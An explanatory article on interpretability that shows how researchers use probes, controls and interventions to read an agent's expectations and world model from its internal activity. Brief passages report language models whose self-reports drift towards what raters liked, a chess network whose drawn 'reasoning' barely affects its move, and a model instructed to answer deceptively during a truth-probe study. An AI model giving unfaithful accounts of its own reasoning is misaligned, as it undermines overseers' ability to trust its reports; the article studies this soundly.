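# Reading an agent's predictions and picture of the world from its internal activity

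## What does it mean to read an agent's predictions instead of asking for them?

Reading an agent's predictions means using a recording of its internal activity to work out what it takes its surroundings to be like and what it expects to happen next. An agent here is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a rat in a maze, a chess-playing network or a language model that uses tools. Neuroscientists have read brains this way for decades, and AI researchers do the same with neural networks in a field called interpretability, which studies what networks compute internally. Both use a decoder, a procedure that takes internal activity and returns a statement, called a reading, about the world or about what the agent expects.

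*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a small-scale example from chess. The researchers trained an image-editing network on chess puzzles. The network receives a picture of the board and draws its move on it, tinting the starting square blue and the destination red. The training did not require it to predict the opponent's reply. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity at the first drawing step, when the picture is still pure noise, and trained a small decoder to identify from it the squares the reply would involve. They excluded the squares of the network's own move, because the decoder could otherwise have scored points just by finding where the network tints the board.

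On 3,679 new puzzles, the decoder reached 47.8% average precision, a measure that rewards ranking the right squares above the wrong ones. Random ranking scores 2.7%. A more informative baseline is a decoder given only a description of the board and the correct first move, with no access to the network, which scored 40.9%. Much of the reply can therefore be guessed from the position and first move, and using the trained network's activity adds about seven percentage points.

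A case like this involves four things that may not match: the present fact (where the pieces stand), the later fact (the reply the opponent actually plays), the internal expectation (whatever in the network's activity represents a reply that hasn't happened yet), and the report (what an agent says or writes about its own beliefs, expectations or reasons).

The network that draws only its own move gives no report of what it expects. But the same researchers trained a video version that draws the whole line of play, including the opponent's replies, and those drawings are close to a report. After a legal first move, all 64 squares of the drawn position are right 99.1% of the time, but the drawn replies are much less accurate. When the first move was correct, the drawn reply was the best one available in 51.4% of puzzles. When the first move was a mistake, that fell to 28.6%, and the drawn reply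 left the network's side with a winning chance 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have, which Razlighi and colleagues call wishful thinking.

The optimistic drawing apparently didn't cause the bad move. When the researchers forced the drawn reply to show either a refutation of the move or a weak answer to it, the network changed its move in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. The drawn future looks like the reasoning behind the network's choice but has almost no effect on it.

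### Agents and their surroundings

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the usual formal description of an agent as a loop. At time *t*, the environment is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*, meaning all the relevant facts about the agent's surroundings. The agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which usually shows only part of that state, and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The environment then moves to a new state *s<sub>t+1</sub>* with probability *P*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*), and the loop repeats.

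A chess player sees the whole board, so only the future is uncertain. Most agents see only part of their environment. A language model working on a computer, for example, may see only the output of its last command, so it has to keep an estimate of everything else, including which files exist and what it has already changed. A world model is whatever inside the agent represents the environment's state and how that state changes. A prediction is an internal state that represents something that has not yet happened. Neither has to involve words, awareness or anything like a mental image.

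### What researchers record

In animals, the raw data are often spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. Electrodes pick up the spikes of nearby neurons, and researchers count each neuron's spikes in short windows of time. This gives them a list of numbers for each window, with one number per neuron.

A neural network computes such lists as it runs, so researchers only have to save them. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation.

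In most current models each position has a running vector that travels up through the stack, and researchers call it the residual stream. A layer reads this vector, along with information from other positions, computes something, and adds the result back:

*h*<sub>next</sub> = *h* + (what the layer computes from *h* and from the other positions).

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information written early can survive to the last layer, and a decoder can read the vector after any layer. The language model OLMo 3 32B has 64 layers and a vector of 5,120 entries, which gives about 330,000 numbers for a single token.

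A network's positions can correspond to things other than words. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela, a chess network with one position for each of the 64 squares. Information about a move tends to be on the squares the move involves, which makes chess unusually convenient to study, since a language model has no such obvious place to look.

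### Why not simply ask?

Unlike a rat or a chess network, a language model can answer questions, but its answers are also a product of its training. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the model first learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, how human raters then label its outputs by how well they match the desired behaviour, and how further training makes the preferred kind of response more frequent. The raters can't see the model's activations, so they can reward an answer for being plausible, modest or agreeable, but not for matching the internal state it describes.

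A model's account of itself may be mistaken, omit most of what mattered, or lean towards what raters liked. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a verbal report as "behavior, not proof of privileged internal access". A model can also contain information that it is unable to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one of nine sentences. Early in the model's training, a decoder identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance.

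People have the same problem in a milder form. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reviews the psychology, starting with Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements and explain themselves from context and general beliefs. In later experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swapped the option a person had picked. Many people justified a choice they had never made, and their explanations differed little from explanations of real choices. People's reports aren't direct measurements, but they are still useful evidence, particularly about what a person was attending to at the time.

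Asking a model about its task also adds the question to its input. The model's activations while answering may then differ from its activations while simply doing the task.

### Built-in and learned world models

Some agents have a part built to make predictions. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward and plans with a model of its environment. The designers either supply this model or train a dedicated module for it, so we know where the model is, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*.

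Other agents have no such part. A model-free agent learns only which actions lead to reward, and a language model's basic training rewards only predicting the next token. If a world model exists in either, it must have arisen because it helped with the task, and nobody knows beforehand which layer holds it or in what form. Li and colleagues cite map-like activity in navigation agents, and a network that was trained on Othello moves and turned out to encode the state of the board in its activations. A similar example in biology is a rat's "place cells", neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot.

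*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The original proof assumed that the agent acts without randomness and sees everything in its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. But the proofs recover the model from the agent's choices alone, so they don't show where the model is in the activations or whether a simple decoder could find it.

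Li and colleagues offer a test for that, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. Call the real living room *w*. A camera turns the room into an image, α(*w*). The early layers of the robot's network turn the image into activations, *f*(α(*w*)). A decoder *g* turns the activations into a location on a floor plan. The network contains a world model of this kind if the decoder's answer matches the robot's true location on the plan, which we can write as φ(*w*):

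*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

This alone is too easy to satisfy, because a sufficiently elaborate *g* could compute the location itself. So the decoder must be simple, usually linear. The model also counts as learned only if no equally simple function can get the same answer directly from the camera image. For example, a linear decoder can already roughly recover some geography from counts of which words occur near each other, so finding geography in a network trained on those counts would show little about the network.

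The test covers only the present state of the world. It doesn't ask whether the robot anticipates where it will be in five seconds.

### Predicting the world and intending an act

In the chess experiment, a state that represents the opponent's reply is a prediction about the world, because the reply is an event in the environment. Razlighi and colleagues also trained a decoder for the network's own next move after that reply, and it did about as well, at 47.1% against 41.4% for the best comparison. That move is also in the future, but a state that represents it is closer to an intention.

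Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make the difference exact. A model of the environment gives the probability of future observations for any given course of action:

Pr(future observations | future actions, history).

A model of the agent turns this around:

Pr(future actions | future observations, history).

A model of the joint system gives the probability of what its two parts will actually do together. An internal state that is sufficient for one kind of prediction can be useless for another.

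Reading an agent's predictions is easy to confuse with predicting its behaviour. If a rat always runs towards food, a decoder that predicts "left" may have found where the rat expects food or only which way it is about to turn. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of neurons in the mouse anterior lateral motor cortex, whose preparatory activity predicts the coming movement. A decoder there can predict what the mouse will do without revealing anything about what the mouse expects to happen in the world.

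Baltieri and colleagues give an example of how much the models can differ. On each turn, an agent either tosses a hidden coin or leaves it alone, and then gets a blurred look at it. A full model of this environment needs infinitely many states, because the agent could leave the coin alone for as long as it liked and each look would shift the odds a little. But if the agent always leaves the coin alone once or twice and then tosses it again, a handful of internal states is enough to predict everything that happens to it. A decoder for those states would do very well on recordings of the agent's behaviour, but we couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the agent left the coin alone for ten turns.

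An agent can also form an intention and not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports puzzles where the middle layers of the chess engine Leela rank the winning move first, but the final layers replace it with a safer one. A reading from the middle layers would be accurate for those layers but would wrongly predict the move Leela plays.

### Is the information there, and is it the agent's own expectation?

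Anyone who claims to have read an agent's prediction has to answer both of these questions, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

To show that information is present, a decoder has to beat a fair comparison, as the chess decoder did by seven points. Success without a comparison means little. As Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of whatever the eye is looking at, but in a form that needs much further processing. A powerful decoder could do that processing itself. Even before any training, a network can carry information. At that stage, the decoder that Rubin and colleagues used could name the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by guessing.

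It is harder to show that the information is the agent's own expectation. The chess decoder learned from the puzzles' correct solutions, so its success shows that the network's activity carries information about the correct reply, but not that the network expected that reply or used the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps don't use. The same problem arises in studies of the brain. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

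An expectation can also be wrong, and correlation alone can't account for that. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual activity depends on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so measuring information alone would not reveal the error. To say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is, we have to look at what the person does with the signal.

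Researchers need to test a reading against the agent's behaviour. They can change the agent's internal state and see whether it acts as the new reading implies. They can also look at the agent's mistakes. If a reading stays correct while the agent acts on a false assumption, the decoder has probably picked up a fact about the environment that the agent isn't using. A reading that goes wrong in the same way and at the same moment as the agent is much more likely to reflect what the agent expected.

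## How does a probe turn internal activity into a statement about the world?

A probe is a small decoder, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. The name comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a small classifier, or probe, to each of many layers in a network. In a network trained to sort photographs into categories, probes near the input named the wrong category 94% of the time, compared with 31% for probes at the last layers.

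A layer can't add information about a photograph that its input lacked. The layers of a network instead rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and a probe measures how far this rearrangement has gone. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion next to a printout of the raw computer code for the same picture. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

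### Training and testing a probe

As a language-model agent works through a long task, the record of its past steps grows until the agent needs to condense the older part. Later, it may need to recall a detail that the condensed version left out. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether these needs can be read from the agent's internal activity just before it acts.

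The researchers first collected 2,521 agent runs on 600 questions, containing 72,912 moments when an agent was about to act. They passed the text the agent had at each moment through a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and stored the activation at the last position, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each activation also needed a label. Another language model read the runs and marked the moments when the agent needed to condense or recall information, so the probe can only be as good as that model's labels.

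Labels are more reliable in a game, because the program running it records where everything is, but researchers have to wait to assign labels about the future. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One of their labels for a square was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, which they could fill in only after the episode had ended.

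The next step is to train the classifier. For a yes-or-no property, the usual choice is logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. Adding *b* gives a score, which the function σ converts into a probability between 0 and 1.

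Suppose an activation has only two entries, *h* = (1.2, 0.4), and the probe has *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The score is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives a probability of about 82% that the property is present.

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each example is −log *p* if the property is present and −log(1 − *p*) if it is absent. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the reading is right and 1.70 if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes with 4,097 adjustable numbers each. The language model's own numbers didn't change, so training the probes couldn't add anything to the activations.

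The 82% may overstate the true probability. When a property is rare, researchers often make each positive example count for more in training, as Wang and colleagues did, and this inflates the probe's probabilities. If one example in four were positive and each positive counted three times, a score of 1.5 would correspond to a true probability of about 60%. For this reason, many studies report a ranking measure called AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

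The last step is to test the probe on episodes left out of its training. Neighbouring moments in one run are nearly identical, so a probe trained on some of them could do well on the others just by recognising the run. Wang and colleagues therefore put all the moments from each question into either the training set or the test set, and repeated the procedure with five different splits. The average AUROC was 0.831 for condensing and 0.765 for recall. Bush and colleagues trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels.

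### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the entries, so it can't, for example, detect that exactly one of two entries is high. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one layer between its input and output, can detect such patterns. Wang and colleagues also tried an MLP with about a million adjustable numbers. It scored 0.827 and 0.763, no better than the linear probe. A weighted sum therefore seems to recover most of what these activations contain about the two needs.

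If the MLP had done much better, it might have been working out the answer itself, like the elaborate decoder in the robot vacuum cleaner example. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that when activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the debate, including an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That seems right if the question is whether the information is there in any form. But we want to know what the agent itself has worked out, and a linear probe is safer for that because it adds little computation of its own. A linear probe can still miss something the network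 stores in a more complicated form, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

Linear probes have worked surprisingly well in practice. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) lists successes in many settings and notes that earlier work didn't explain why deep, non-linear networks can be read this way.

### What the controls rule out

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what to compare that score with. Researchers use several comparisons because a probe can score well for more than one uninteresting reason.

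The simplest control is to shuffle the labels at random among the examples, train the probe again, and measure its score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, did this ten times and averaged the results. For numerical targets, it reported the share of the shuffled-label error that the real probe removed. If the error is 40 with shuffled labels and 10 with real ones, that share is 75%. The control catches scores that come from chance, from one label being very common, or from a mistake that lets test answers leak into training.

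Shuffling doesn't detect when a probe has memorised recurring items. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it receives the vector for "walk". Such a probe has memorised a label for each word, so its success doesn't show whether the network represents grammar.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise tags for individual words. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

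In a test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe on the first layer got 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of random tags right. The difference between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. An MLP, which is a more powerful probe, got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points better at identifying parts of speech but far better at memorising random tags. Shrinking the MLP's inner layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

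Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe got only 65.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's second layer, presumably because word identity is harder to extract there. Selectivity can also conflict with other tests. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe got 74.5% of random tags right, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task is also designed for single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences.

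Recent studies adapt the idea to the shortcuts possible in their own data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had language models reason in writing and stored the activation at each token. They inserted each activation into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether that answer was correct. They then trained a probe to predict the label. But activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could gain accuracy by estimating how far along the reasoning was.

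Two controls measured how much of the probes' score came from position. One gave every activation at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Across 25 tasks, probes trained on the real labels for LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged an AUROC of 0.836, while the controls reached 0.615 and 0.552, so position accounts for some of the score but not most of it.

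Researchers can also compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe fitted to the same network before training. Even random layers mix their inputs in ways that can help a classifier. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through the untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained versions, researchers can't credit its success to anything the network learned.

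Researchers can also give the same kind of probe the raw observation, such as the robot's camera image, to check whether the answer was already easy to read there. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. A linear predictor given the information in the prompt estimated that strategy almost as well as the activation probe did. This estimate is little more than a count of past moves. But the linear predictor was near chance at predicting the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium takes a non-linear calculation, so the network must have done some of it before the point where the probe was applied.

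A similar check makes the result for agents that need to condense their history less convincing. A predictor given only the length of the text and the number of turns scored 0.751 for condensing, so much of the probe's 0.831 could come from activations that reflect the text's length. Scores also varied by several hundredths between splits. For recall, length and turns gave only 0.552 against the probe's 0.765, which is much better evidence that the activations contain something more.

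Finally, researchers can train a probe on one task and test it on another. A probe that relies on a quirk of the first task's questions should then fail. When Mehrafarin and Konstas did this, their probes beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks for each of two models. For LLaMA, the average AUROC was 0.71 when the new task involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when it didn't, so part of what the probes had learned was general and part was specific to the original task.

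### Why passing one control is not enough

Hewitt and Liang's results include a case where two controls lead to different conclusions. They ran the word vectors from ELMo through upper layers that had never been trained. A linear probe on the output got 96.3% of parts of speech right, with a selectivity of 20.6, even though those layers had learned nothing about language. Anyone who checked only the control task would have missed this, because the probe was clearly doing more than memorising random tags.

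Comparing accuracy only with that of a probe on the untrained network is also misleading. The probe on ELMo's trained second layer scored 96.6%, only 0.3 points more than the probe on the untrained layers, but its selectivity was 31.4, nearly eleven points higher. Accuracy alone would suggest that training these layers added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the probe on the untrained layers relied heavily on word identity, while the probe on the trained layer had less access to it and had to use something the network had learned.

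In the game experiment, a probe for the opponent's strategy could easily pass a shuffled-label test, because the activations do contain the strategy. But we would still learn little about the model's reasoning from the probe when a count of moves in the prompt predicts the strategy nearly as well.

### Information the network doesn't use

A probe that passes every one of these tests may still be reading information that the network doesn't use.

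Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover a property that doesn't help a network do its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any answer. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. In a further test, the probe's accuracy was 61.4% for networks that started with random word vectors.

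In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, uses the information a probe finds, by deleting that information. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on from BERT's activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing, then checked whether BERT could still predict words.

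A probe could read broad parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and deleting that information cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information. A probe could also read where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly better than before.

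BERT may still use phrase boundaries elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may process them in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting the phrase-boundary information lowered its score by 0.8 points.

### Changing the activation

Deleting information is one kind of intervention. Another is to push the activation along the probe's own direction and let the network continue from there:

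*h*′ = *h* + α*w*.

The number α sets how hard to push and which way. In the earlier example, α = −0.6 turns *h* = (1.2, 0.4) into *h*′ = (0, 1). The probe's score falls from 1.5 to −1.5 and its probability from 0.82 to 0.18, so the reading switches from "present" to "absent". This switch follows from the arithmetic and would happen with any network, so the experiment is to see what the agent does next.

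The researchers need to say beforehand how the agent's behavior should change. If the reading was "the opponent is about to take the bishop", then reversing it should make the agent less inclined to protect the bishop. A large change to the agent's internal activity in almost any direction will disturb its behavior, so seeing it do something different isn't enough. Good experiments compare the chosen change with random ones of the same size and check that the output still makes sense.

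Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this kind of comparison on a truth probe in the language model Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a sum of recurring components called features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False".

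Deleting the probe's own features also changed the probe's reading much more than deleting the shared features did, but it changed fewer of the model's answers. A large change in the reading therefore doesn't indicate a large change in what the model is doing.

A successful intervention shows that a part of the activation can drive the behaviour, at the layer and on the inputs tested, but not that we have labelled that part correctly. In one set of 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", without making the model more accurate. The features pushed the model towards answering "True", which isn't the same as controlling its honesty. An intervention can also create an activation that never occurs naturally and set off processes that are normally idle.

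A push alone also doesn't separate a prediction from an intention, since a rat could go left after a push to either its "food on the left" state or its "about to turn left" state. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the situation. If the left arm of the maze is blocked but a detour leads to the food, a rat that expects food on the left should take it.

A failed intervention is even harder to interpret, because the probe may be at fault. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) chose to study the birth years of famous people in the language model Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that works. They took the activation for one person, replaced only its component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's answer changed to that decade.

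A probe fitted with no penalty on large weights matched the training data best, but swapping along its direction left the average squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the direction of a probe fitted with a penalty cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction fitted directly to change the answer.

The reason is in the formula for the probe's weight along each independent direction of variation in the activations:

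weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Suppose the activations hardly vary along some direction, with a variance of 0.0001, and have an accidental covariance of 0.001 with birth year. Without a penalty the weight is 10. If λ/*n* is 0.1, it drops to about 0.01. An unpenalised probe can therefore end up pointing mostly along directions that the network ignores.

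Testing on new examples doesn't always reveal this. It did for birth years, but in a small network trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate on new data, even though pushing along its direction did nothing. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well the intervention works. They chose from only about a dozen candidates, but they scored the chosen penalty on the same data they used to select it, so a stricter test would use new cases.

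A probe's weight vector *w* may be the wrong direction for an intervention, even when the probe fits well. Suppose the first entry of an activation carries the property plus some noise, and the second carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so it gives the second a negative weight. Pushing the activation along *w* would therefore change the second entry, even though the property never affects it.

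Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the direction of a probe's weights with the direction of its activation pattern. In LLaMA, the activation pattern almost exactly matched the difference between the two classes' average activations, but its typical similarity to the probe's weights was only 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For their interventions, they used class averages instead of probe weights.

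A weak effect on a model's output is hard to interpret. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent which broader category a term belongs to. The relation was readable in all four, but in Qwen3 14B the directions the method found had little influence on the words the model predicted. Qwen3 may make little use of these relations, or the method may have found the wrong directions.

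## How is a decoded prediction checked against what happens later?

To test whether an agent's activity carries information about the future, researchers record the activity at one moment and wait to see what happens. If *h<sub>t</sub>* is the activation at step *t*, and *y<sub>t+k</sub>* is some fact about the environment *k* steps later, they train a probe to get from one to the other:

probe<sub>*k*</sub>(*h<sub>t</sub>*) ≈ *y<sub>t+k</sub>*.

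The number *k* is the horizon. Suppose a coding agent works on a program for 60 steps and fixes the program's bug at step 40. The question is whether the program passes its tests. With a horizon of 10, the activation at step 25 gets the label "no" and the one at step 35 gets "yes".

Researchers train a separate probe for each horizon *k* and plot its score against *k*. At *k* = 0 the probe reads the present. The score usually falls as *k* grows, and the horizon where it reaches chance is an estimate of how far ahead the activity is informative.

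The simplest score is accuracy, the share of readings that match the outcome. AUROC, also called AUC, measures how well the probe ranks events that happen above those that don't, and guessing scores 0.5. Calibration measures whether the probe's probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that it gives a 70% chance should happen.

Two details of the design can distort the curve. The last steps of a run have no distant future, so they can't be scored at long horizons, and the curve may bend only because the cases have changed. Researchers can avoid this by dropping the same final steps at every horizon. They should also count time in steps, not as a fraction of the run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that nobody knows where the halfway point of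 a run is until it has ended, so testing a decoder "halfway through" uses information that wasn't available at that point.

### What else can produce a good score

A good score shows that the activity at step *t* is correlated with a later fact. The agent may still have expected nothing.

The decoder may be doing the forecasting itself. For example, a garden robot's network might register dark clouds because the robot has to adjust its camera to the light. A probe trained on whether it rained an hour later will learn to output "rain" whenever the network registers dark clouds. The network needn't represent anything about rain, because the probe learned the link from its training labels. Even a linear probe can do this, since it needs only one weight to get from clouds to rain.

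More powerful decoders can predict much more. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a forecaster to read the text of a single run of a reasoning model and estimate how likely the model was to give the same answer again. They ran the model ten times on each question to get the labels. The forecaster began as a copy of the model and did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. Performance fell when the researchers left the copy unchanged and trained only a small output stage on top of it, so part of the skill came from training the forecaster. The forecaster is therefore useful for predicting behavior, but its success is weak evidence of what the model itself expected.

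A second possibility is that the state changes slowly. If a door is open now, it will probably be open in three steps, and a probe that reads only the present will do well at short horizons. We can work out what its curve would look like. Let *A* be the AUC of the present reading, and let *r* be the chance that the present label simply carries over to step *t* + *k*. If the label is otherwise a fresh draw, unrelated to the present, then

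AUC at horizon *k* = 0.5 + *r*(*A* − 0.5).

With *A* = 0.9, the score is 0.7 when half the labels carry over and 0.58 when a fifth do. This smooth decline looks just like foresight fading with distance.

The activity and the outcome may also share a cause, such as the difficulty of the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two real programming tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate, without using any information from the run itself, scores an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUC is exactly 0.50 because every run gets the same score. A probe that detects task difficulty from the agent's activity would do equally well without detecting anything about how a particular run is going.

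Task difficulty can even reverse an apparent relationship. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, runs were longer on harder tasks, so failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones overall. When runs on the same task were compared, failed runs tended to be shorter.

Finally, the agent's own actions help bring about the later state. If an agent has decided to delete a file, its activity predicts the file's absence, but that activity may represent an intention rather than a prediction about the world. This matters most where actions have lasting effects. *Last Step Matters* (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step and found that confidence partway through a run predicted the outcome better in coding than in research tasks. It suggests that this is because a coding agent's commands create and change files, which constrains what the agent can do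 later. It also found that agents switched approaches less often in coding tasks.

### Where the errors fall

Suppose a rat chooses between two arms of a maze in 100 trials, and we know from its choices which arm it expects to contain food. The rat is right in 90 trials. Decoder A reads the rat's expectation perfectly. Decoder B predicts where the food is from other information in the rat's brain, such as the sights and smells of the maze, without using the expectation. Both decoders correctly identify the arm with food in 90 trials.

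| Trials | Rat's expectation | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | right | right | right |
| 10 | right | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right |

No score computed against the food's location can tell the two decoders apart. But A is wrong in exactly the 10 trials where the rat is wrong, while B is right in those trials and wrong in 10 others. Scored against the rat's expectation, A is right in all 100 trials and B in only 80. If a decoder and the rat each made 10 errors in 100 trials independently, we would expect them to be wrong together in about one trial.

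Trials where the agent is wrong are therefore far more useful for testing a decoder than trials where it is right. Tests on only a highly competent agent may never include a case that could show that the decoder is wrong. A decoder of the agent's expectations also shouldn't predict what happens better than the agent does.

However, a decoder can make the same errors as the rat without reading its expectation. Suppose a light usually marks the arm with food, and in the 10 bad trials the experimenter puts it on the wrong side. A decoder that reads only "light on the left" will then make the same mistakes as the rat. To rule this out, we need trials in which the light is the same but the rat's expectation differs, perhaps because some rats have learned to distrust the light. A decoder of the rat's next turn would also share all its errors, since we inferred the expectation from the turn. Blocking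 the arm but leaving a detour to the food, as described earlier, would separate the expectation from the turn.

### Can a representation be wrong?

If an internal state counts as representing food on the left only when food really is on the left, the agent can never falsely represent food there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that this problem affects the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of carrying information, on which a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Probes rely on a looser, statistical link, so the agent's representation can be wrong.

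Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information in its task, and they can misrepresent it. The third criterion is meant to explain errors. For example, a language model might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change only the activation that marks the word's part of speech, so that it marks a noun, and check whether the model rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word.

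This test also applies to predictions. Suppose an agent is about to submit a program that will fail, and a reading indicates that the agent expects it to pass. We change the agent's internal state to "will fail" and see whether the agent keeps working. A decoder like B can't supply such a case, because when the agent is mistaken, B's reading is already correct.

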